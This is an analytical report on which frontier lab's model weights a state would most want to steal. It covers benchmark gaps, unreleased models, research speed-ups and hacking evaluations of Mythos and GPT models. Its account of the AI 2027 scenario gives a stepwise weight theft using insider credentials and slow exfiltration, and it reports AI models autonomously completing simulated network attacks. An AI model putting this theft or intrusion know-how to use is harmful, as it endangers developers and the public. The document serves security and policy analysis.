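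Small errors matter because the ratio divides one small difference by another. In the November example, the ratio would be 0.56 if the true scores were 170 for GPT-6 Astra and 165 for the fallback, but 0.14 if they were 168 and 167. Each model's score differs by only 2 points between these cases, and refits move scores by more than that. Epoch compared the average open-weight gap of about 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the July 2026 scores.

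Tuning to benchmarks is a more systematic problem. A developer can train a model on material that resembles popular tests, and the model's scores then overstate how well it works in practice. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between open and closed models.

*How far behind are open models?* supports this with a comparison of nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose data developers can't access. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The figures predate the newest models, and the two sets of benchmarks may differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance alone.

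If tuning inflates the fallback's score, rivals' models are better substitutes than they appear. On the trend, a fallback nine months behind Fable 5.2 would score 163.5, which is 10.5 points lower. The ratio on 9 November would then have been 5.5 ÷ 10.5, or 0.52, instead of 0.375.

Public scores may also understate what a thief would get from Anthropic. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested the model before launch. Some testers included the weaker model's answers in the score, while others tried to exclude them. A thief running the weights on its own computers could leave out the switch to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable is the same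 underlying model as Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations.

### Leads compared with intrusions

There is no public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, so nobody can say how long it takes. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years, but that is the time until discovery, not until the theft. A bribed employee with the right access might need only days, but a patient operation against a well-guarded network could easily outlast a seven-week lead.

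If the lead changes about every seven weeks, it will change three or four times during an operation that takes six months from choosing a target to copying the weights. The planners therefore have little reason to choose whichever company is ahead at the start. A rational planner would weigh how likely each company is to be near the top at the time of the break-in against how hard it is to break into. For that planner, OpenAI and Anthropic are close substitutes even when one is 5 points ahead.

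Standings can change much more over a year. Anthropic's best model on the ECI in August 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, which scores 144.3 in the July 2026 data. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model, released a month earlier, scores 145.0. On those scores, a capability seeker had nothing to gain from stealing Anthropic's weights, yet less than a year later Anthropic's ratio was 0.97. The difference between Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 is well within the margin of error, and tuning may have inflated Qwen3's score, but correcting for these would not have made Anthropic look like OpenAI's equal in August 2025.

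A state that can keep its access to a developer's weights has even less reason to care who leads. On 9 November, a state with lasting access to OpenAI's weights would have had the second-best model, and about a week later it could have copied one that roughly tied for first. It would probably not copy every release, because each copy means moving another very large file past the company's defences. But it would still have access to a series of models, and when two developers keep overtaking each other, their series are about equally valuable.

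Delay makes a stolen model less valuable. If free models are three to seven months behind, a state that steals a model already that old may be able to download one as good. The stolen model is also less useful if defenders have been using the same model in the meantime. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's partners had started using Mythos to find and fix flaws before that announcement. If a state had needed until the summer to steal Mythos, many of the flaws the model was good at finding would already have been public.

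## Does a developer's best unreleased model have a substitute?

Public rankings such as the Epoch Capabilities Index mostly cover models that outsiders can test. A thief inside a developer's network could also copy a model that only the company's staff use, or one still in training, and either might be well ahead of anything in the rankings. The gap between the best models a thief could steal from two companies may therefore be much larger or smaller than the gap between those companies in the rankings.

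### What the developers are holding back

Nobody has published a measurement of this hidden gap, but insiders describe it as large. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. The story draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources and gives no benchmark scores. In one public result, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Mills's sources also describe rapid advances in cybersecurity and AI research, which may matter more to an intelligence service than theorems.

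Developers normally have a model for some time before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, six months amounts to 7 points. The best closed models led the best open ones by 8 points in early 2026, so a thief who got a closed model six months before its release would have almost twice the usual advantage over the best open model. But companies now release models much more often than in 2023, so GPT-4's delay may be a poor guide to current delays.

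Even a model that a company has announced can be hard to rank against others. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a very large jump, but warns that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend. Lohn notes that China would have to steal Mythos to test it, and the same is true of any model that nobody outside the company has used. The lack of outside testing also makes it hard to judge how much harm a theft would do, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

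The hidden gap could widen if developers keep more of their best models internal. Mills reports a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected a public release. One interviewee thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, partly so that competitors could not distill the original. Competitors could then copy the cheaper models by training on their answers, but anyone who wanted the original would have to steal it. However, the need to earn money from expensive models gives companies a reason to release them.

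### How a small lead could become a long one

The strongest reason to prefer one company's unreleased model is that it might speed up the thief's own AI research. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using a future "GPT-8" internally to make research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could get the same boost, which would make it much easier to overtake the leaders. If the model gave no such boost, Banerjee thinks it might not be as valuable to steal.

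The arithmetic is simple if "a year of progress" means what researchers would achieve in 12 months without AI help:

**Months needed for a year of progress = 12 ÷ speed-up**

A fivefold speed-up cuts the time needed for a year of progress to 2.4 months, and a twofold one cuts it to six. If a state with no speed-up starts six months behind a developer with a fivefold one, then after 12 months the developer has made five years of progress and the state has made one. The gap has grown from half a year of progress to four and a half years. If the state steals the model at the start and uses it equally well, it also makes five years of progress, and the gap stays at half a year.

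The effect may also compound, because faster research produces a better model sooner, and that model speeds up research further. A small difference in capability can matter this much only if the speed-up rises steeply as models improve. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer that each extra point on Epoch's index has recently multiplied the speed-up by a larger factor than before.

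How good a substitute a slower rival's model would be depends on what the state is trying to do. In this hypothetical case, the preferred model gives a fivefold speed-up, the rival's gives a twofold one and the fallback gives none:

| What the state values | Gain from preferred model | Gain from rival's model | Substitution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a fixed goal one year of progress away | 9.6 months saved | 6 months saved | 0.63 |
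| Getting as far as possible in 12 months | 4 extra years of progress | 1 extra year of progress | 0.25 |

The rival's model would be a fairly good substitute for a state that only wants to reach today's frontier, but a state racing the leader would lose three quarters of the gain by using it.

Actual speed-ups seem to be closer to twofold than fivefold. The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took 11 weeks and included interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed,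 and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's evidence as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold.

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which would fit a year of progress into 7.1 months. A thief would gain less than this, because free models also speed up research. One of the group's forecasts puts the speed-up in May 2026 at 1.2. If free models are about six months behind and give a state that much help, it can already make a year of progress in 10 months, and stealing Anthropic's best model would save it about three more months. That is valuable, but it would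 not move a country from far behind into the lead.

### When the speed-up fails to transfer

These calculations assume that the thief has enough computing power to use the model as the developer does. A state with fewer chips than the developer would run fewer copies and test fewer of their ideas, so the same weights would give it a smaller speed-up.

They also hold only if nothing else slows research. Suppose half of the original 12 months goes on experiments that no model can shorten. The fivefold model then speeds up only the other six months, so a year of progress takes 6 + 6 ÷ 5, or 7.2 months. With the twofold model it takes nine. The difference between the two models halves, from 3.6 months to 1.8, and the substitution ratio for a state in a race doubles to 0.5. Bottlenecks therefore make a rival's model a better substitute, because they reduce the stronger model's overall speedup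 more than the weaker one's.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a state stealing an unreleased model is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), offered as a month-by-month forecast of how AI might develop. In January 2027, its leading American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of the company's research on algorithms. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, partly because it is dangerous and partly to concentrate on research, but Chinese spies in the company know about it.

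China's leaders have already considered stealing the previous model, Agent-1. They expect to get perhaps one chance, so they must either act early or wait for a better model while OpenBrain's security improves. In February 2027 they order the theft of Agent-2. The attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into about 25 servers and extract the encryption keys. They copy about 4% of the three-terabyte model from each server, slowly enough to avoid a big spike in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

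No other company in the scenario would be much of a substitute for OpenBrain. Its competitors are three to nine months behind it, and China's best company is about six months behind in mid-2026. If value rises evenly with each month of progress, a competitor three months behind OpenBrain has a substitution ratio of 0.5, and one six or more months behind has a ratio of zero. China fixates on OpenBrain because the story was written with one clear leader.

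In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario from April 2025, Dean (2025) explains the security assumptions. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for protecting weights as of December 2024, with Google possibly at level 3, and expected the leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026. To meet a level by Dean's definition, a company must have a 95% chance of withstanding the matching class of attacker for two months. In the forecast, OpenBrain reaches level 4 only after the theft prompts it to act.

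The security forecast has held up fairly well, since the reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written by some of the scenario's authors and dated August, doubted that either company deserved level 3 because neither was secure against its own AI agents, though it said protection of the weights alone might be better. It also said China had probably not merged its AI companies into one national project, which the scenario had predicted would happen by then.

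AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the speed predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The August update raised this to between 70% and 90%. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that if a company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training method, and possibly the weights too.

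As of early December 2026, no theft of this kind is publicly known, but the scenario's date for it is two months away. The assumption of a single leader looks weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, at least in public.

### Can an attacker tell who is ahead?

Rivals have repeatedly matched new models within weeks. OpenAI took only about a week to match Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready while the public scores still showed OpenAI 5 points behind. During that week, the public ranking exaggerated the gap, and a thief inside OpenAI's network could have found an excellent substitute for Fable.

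The Frontier Model Forum adds that recent models follow long-term trends rather than making a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026, and they were largely right. This evidence is weaker for unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, while the internal models make the acceleration clear. Mills's report doesn't establish which company is ahead, because both could have models far beyond their public ones and one could still be far ahead of the other.

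A state that can't tell which company leads may treat them as equal even when they aren't. In the race described earlier, one unreleased model would give four extra years of progress and the other would give one. If the state thinks each company is equally likely to have the better model, stealing either model is worth 2.5 extra years on average, so the substitution ratio is 1 when the state chooses its target. If it is 70% sure that Anthropic leads, Anthropic's model is worth 3.1 years on average and OpenAI's 1.9, for a ratio of 0.61.

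Knowing the answer would raise the expected gain from 2.5 years to four, so the state has good reason to spy on developers before stealing any weights. Test results and internal forecasts are much smaller than weights, and employees can remember them. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the data METR saw included benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. A spy who obtained this data would learn much more about Anthropic than anyone could from public rankings, but would need similar information from OpenAI to compare the two.

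Even a developer's confidential estimates may not establish how much its models speed up its research. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. If a developer is this unsure how much its own models help, a foreign intelligence service will struggle to rank two developers and may choose the one that is easier to break into.

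## Do models from different developers have different strengths?

A model's overall score is a good guide for a thief only if models with higher overall scores are also better at the thief's task. A hacking unit, for example, has no need for a model that answers chemistry questions well. If OpenAI's models were strong in one field and Anthropic's in another, two models with the same overall score could be poor substitutes for each other.

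### General ability and "Claudiness"

Analysts can check how common such specialities are with principal component analysis, a standard way to condense a large table of numbers. Here the table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The first component captures nearly all the variation if models that do well in physics always do well in programming too, and much less if the two skills are unrelated.

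In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025), Epoch AI applied this method to the scores behind its capabilities index. The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the main ones were fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains very difficult mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which contains advanced science questions. A model that ranks high on this component therefore tends to do well at science, mathematics and programming.

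The other half of the variation mostly looks like noise rather than evidence of specialities. Epoch compared the size of each component with the size expected from a table of random numbers with the same shape. Only the second component was even slightly larger than chance would produce.

Epoch named that second component "Claudiness". It had large positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, for example to operate a computer or do office work. It had negative weights on video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. When the author showed a colleague the weights, the colleague answered "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component all came from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5, all came from OpenAI.

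Epoch AI's method may have made the models look more alike than they are. Most models have scores for only some of the tests, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar cases. A model that was unusually strong in a field where nobody had tested it would have received an ordinary score. Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities test scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single general factor.

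### Correlations between benchmarks

A simpler check is to compare how different tests rank models. The rank correlation between two tests is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in programming almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

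These figures exaggerate how well the tests agree about current rivals, because many of the models came out years apart. Nearly any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each release one model a year for four years, and that both of this year's models always beat both of last year's. Suppose also that two tests disagree every single year about which company's model is better. Each of the eight models then differs by one place between the two rankings:

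**Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 8 ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.90**

Here n is the number of models. Scores on the two tests are strongly correlated (0.90), but a thief choosing between this year's two models would pick OpenAI's based on one test and Anthropic's based on the other.

Epoch acknowledges this problem in its newsletter, citing FrontierMath and METR's time horizons as benchmarks that correlate strongly with others even though current models differ on them. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common, which is very little data for a correlation.

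### Scores for one field

Comparing each model's score in one field with its own overall score is a better way to see how rivals of the same age differ. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates the field score by re-estimating a model's capability from only that field's benchmarks, while keeping the difficulty and steepness already estimated for each benchmark. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 is as good at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

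The method can show that one company's models are unusually good or bad at something, but not whether AI as a whole is improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch scales each field to rise at the same pace as the general index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's Claude models, including the recent ones, had done better at software engineering than their general scores would predict. Claude models had done worse at mathematics, but the gap seemed to be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within 1 point of their general scores.

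### Deep and contingent explanations

A thief would also want to know why one component explains so much, because that affects whether the pattern will hold for a task that nobody has tested. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at all sorts of tasks, so a developer that raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to work on all of them.

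In the deep world, a state with one task in mind can rank the companies' models by overall score. A rival model that is close overall will also be close at the task, even if the task is obscure. In the contingent world, the state has to find out how well each model does the task itself. Its choice is easiest when the task resembles something many customers pay for, such as programming, because every leading developer has a reason to train for it. Models may differ more at work with little commercial demand, such as analysing military radar data, where one developer may happen to have suitable training material that another lacks.

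Epoch sees some evidence on each side. Early language models trained on ordinary web text beat specialized systems at many language tasks, which fits the deep world. But AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and useless for anything else. Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and Claude did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data also supports the contingent world, though the extra training might improve models at other tasks too.

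If a developer can add a missing skill to its model by training on the right data, a state with such data, enough chips and skilled staff could add that skill to whichever model it managed to steal.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Hacking is the best area for comparing different developers' models, because it matters to states and an outside body has tested rival models on the same tasks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. At the time, Anthropic estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

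The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses two kinds of hacking test. Narrow tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, and range in difficulty from beginner to expert. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

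The AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos was the first model to finish this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded on expert-level narrow tasks 73% of the time.

Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the two models performed about equally. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert tasks, while Mythos was now at 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos, but a difference of one means very little with so few attempts. If both models had a 25% chance of finishing each run, their totals would still differ about four times in five.

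The institute also tested another model from each company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the expert tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Each company's best model was 19 or 20 percentage points ahead of its other one, while the two best were less than 3 points apart. For a hacking unit, getting either company's best model mattered much more than which company it came from.

GPT-5.5's result also shows that a restricted release doesn't reliably indicate a uniquely dangerous model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict guardrails and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders, Axios reports. Guardrails don't stop a thief who has the weights, so as far as these first tests could show, a state could have gained about the same hacking skill by stealing OpenAI's publicly sold model as by stealing the one Anthropic was holding back.

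### The later Mythos checkpoint

The tie ended when the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos. Its earlier test had used an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

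Six out of ten against three out of ten is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer Mythos also came out ahead on other tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and put the newer version about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The uncertainty is large, with 90% ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. On the same index, the early version of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5.

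Epoch adds that Anthropic's partners had the stronger version from 7 April. OpenAI had therefore matched an earlier version of Mythos while Anthropic was already supplying a better one. A thief inside Anthropic's network who copied the wrong checkpoint could have ended up with no advantage over GPT-5.5.

Many of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which made the difference hard to see. In the institute's suite of narrow tasks, for example, six tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed a limit on how much text the model could process. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a clear gap.

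Hacking includes at least two skills, which Epoch AI assesses separately: finding flaws in software and building working exploits for them. It found much stronger evidence of a jump at Mythos in building exploits. Organisations reported many more flaws after Mythos arrived, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, widely used and heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main advantages at finding flaws seem to have been fewer false alarms and better identification of serious flaws. An older or rival model may have been nearly as good for a state that only wanted to find flaws.

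### What the test networks leave out

The ranges are easier than most real targets. Each test starts with the attacker already inside the network. The two spring ranges had no active defenders, little of the protective software that a real company would use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

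This limit also affects comparisons, because two models could finish the same undefended range equally often even if one does far more that a defender would notice. A criminal gang attacking neglected networks might not care, but an intelligence service usually wants to stay hidden, and these tests don't measure which model is better at that.

The institute also capped each run at 100 million tokens, and both models would probably have done better with more. A state with plenty of chips could make up for a somewhat weaker model by allowing more tokens per run or by making more runs. Three independent runs with a 30% chance of success each are slightly more likely to produce at least one success than a single run with a 60% chance. Repeated attempts are easy on a practice network, but each failure against a real target may alert the defenders.

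### Who led at hacking later in 2026

The Decoder reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had led on that range for about three months at most, but had expected its lead to last six to 18 months.

The AI Security Institute has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of these models, OpenAI's newest, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

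Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the test conditions were close to those of a thief who has removed them, and the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do.

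| Test | Anthropic's best result | OpenAI's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, first comparison | 68.6% (early Mythos Preview) | 71.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| The Last Ones, first comparison | 3 of 10 runs (early Mythos Preview) | 2 of 10 runs (GPT-5.5) |
| The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 runs (later Mythos Preview) | 3 of 10 runs (GPT-5.5) |
| Cooling Tower, May | 3 of 10 runs (later Mythos Preview) | None |
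| The Last Ones, July | Second place (Mythos 5) | First place (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Zero Energy, December | Not yet tested | Every completed run (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) |

A state would learn from the December result that OpenAI's weights are worth having for this kind of work, but not whether Anthropic's would be just as good, because the institute has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

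The quick changes in the lead fit the deep explanation fairly well. The institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports signs that several developers' models are getting better at hacking at roughly the same time. If so, a company that catches up in general ability will usually catch up in hacking, whether or not it tries to.

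That only makes OpenAI and Anthropic substitutes for each other, because only their models are close in general ability. Epoch's article on Mythos lists developers' published results on CyScenarioBench, another test of complete attacks. Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished none. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Gemini 3 Pro was already five months old when Mythos Preview appeared. Still, a model that is moderately weaker in general can fail completely at a long task, because one step it can't manage ends the attempt.

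Open-weight models show the same effect. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute found in July that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about as good as Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks but fell behind even the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. The institute treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. If they hold up, a state planning long attacks would gain more from stealing a closed model than a state that needs help with single tasks.

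### Do the old profiles still hold?

Weakness at mathematics helped to define "Claudiness" in late 2025, but by June 2026 Anthropic led in that field. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier early in 2026.

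OpenAI then retook the lead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the same tier. Lee gives it a mathematics score of 170 on Epoch's scale, a record and 4 points above its general score. OpenAI also describes Astra as the best model at operating a computer, one of the skills that set Claude apart in 2025.

Claude's advantage at software engineering has lasted much longer. Lee found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in this field, 3 points above its general score, while GPT-6 Astra scored 164, 2 points below its own. On a separate test of programming agents, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 first with 70 points and GPT-6 Astra on 67. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have the same weakness. Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering even though it came first overall in their tests.

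For programming, however, a thief has more companies to choose from. Artificial Analysis found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model ran inside its own developer's programming tool, so the scores partly measure the tools, and a thief who runs the weights in different software may get somewhat different results.

### How much specialisation changes the choice

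Lee's figures allow estimates of substitution ratios for particular fields, given two assumptions. The first is that the fallback scores 158 in every field, 8 points below GPT-6 Astra's general score. That gap is in line with the average that Epoch found in early 2026. The second is that Fable 5.1's mathematics score is the same as its general score, as was nearly true of Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

| What the state wants | Preferred model | Rival's model | Substitution ratio |
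|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Software engineering | Claude Fable 5.1, 167 | GPT-6 Astra, 164 | 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 |
| Mathematics | GPT-6 Astra, 170 | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50 |

On these numbers, specialisation makes one developer's model a moderately worse substitute for another's. A state that can't steal its first choice still gets between half and two thirds of the gain in a single field, compared with three quarters in general. Specialisation has a larger effect on which company the state would try first. A state that went by the general scores would attack OpenAI, but if it wanted a model for programming, it would miss out on a third of the possible gain.

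The ratios are lower for tasks at the limit of what any model can do. In May 2026 no model except Mythos had finished Cooling Tower, so every rival's ratio appeared to be zero for a unit that needed a model able to finish an attack like that. Ten attempts per model may be too few to establish this, since a model with a one-in-five chance of success fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time. For the easier 32-step attack, GPT-5.5's ratio was 0.5, because it finished half as many runs as Mythos and no free model was known to finish any.

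Most of these differences are also short-lived. At 14 points of progress a year, the 3-point gap in software engineering equals about 2.6 months and the 6-point gap in mathematics about five. A different developer took the lead in mathematics between June and September, and on The Last Ones between May and July. A state planning a long theft can't rely on either of these leads any more than on the overall lead. Anthropic's advantage in software engineering is the most likely to last, so a state that wants a model for programming has a steady but modest reason to prefer Anthropic.

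## Which American models have Chinese companies been accused of copying, and why those?

No state is publicly known to have stolen model weights, so there is no record of which company's weights a state would choose. The closest evidence comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American officials and developers accuse Chinese AI companies of doing this with American models, and have named many of the models involved. The Chinese companies could use several developers' models at once, so their choices give some idea of whether a copier treats those models as interchangeable.

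AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case of copying in a November 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. With this method, a student model learns to answer like a teacher model without access to the teacher's weights. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts.

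### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory (AA26-251A) published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The table combines details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The date for MiniMax comes from Anthropic.

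| Company | American models it allegedly used | When | Skills it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of GPT, and Grok 4 | From late 2024 | Step-by-step reasoning, legal work, agentic tasks, writing |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and versions of Gemini | From mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics, agentic reasoning, computer vision |
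| Alibaba | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 | Late 2025 | Customer service, agentic tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude Opus and Sonnet, the programming tool Claude Code, and Gemini | By February 2026 | Step-by-step reasoning, material for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and several versions of GPT-5 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Reasoning, programming, agentic tasks |
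| Z.AI | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

All six companies allegedly used Claude, five used GPT, three used Gemini and only DeepSeek used Grok. This order roughly matches the developers' ranking by general score in July 2026. Each company allegedly used models from at least two developers.

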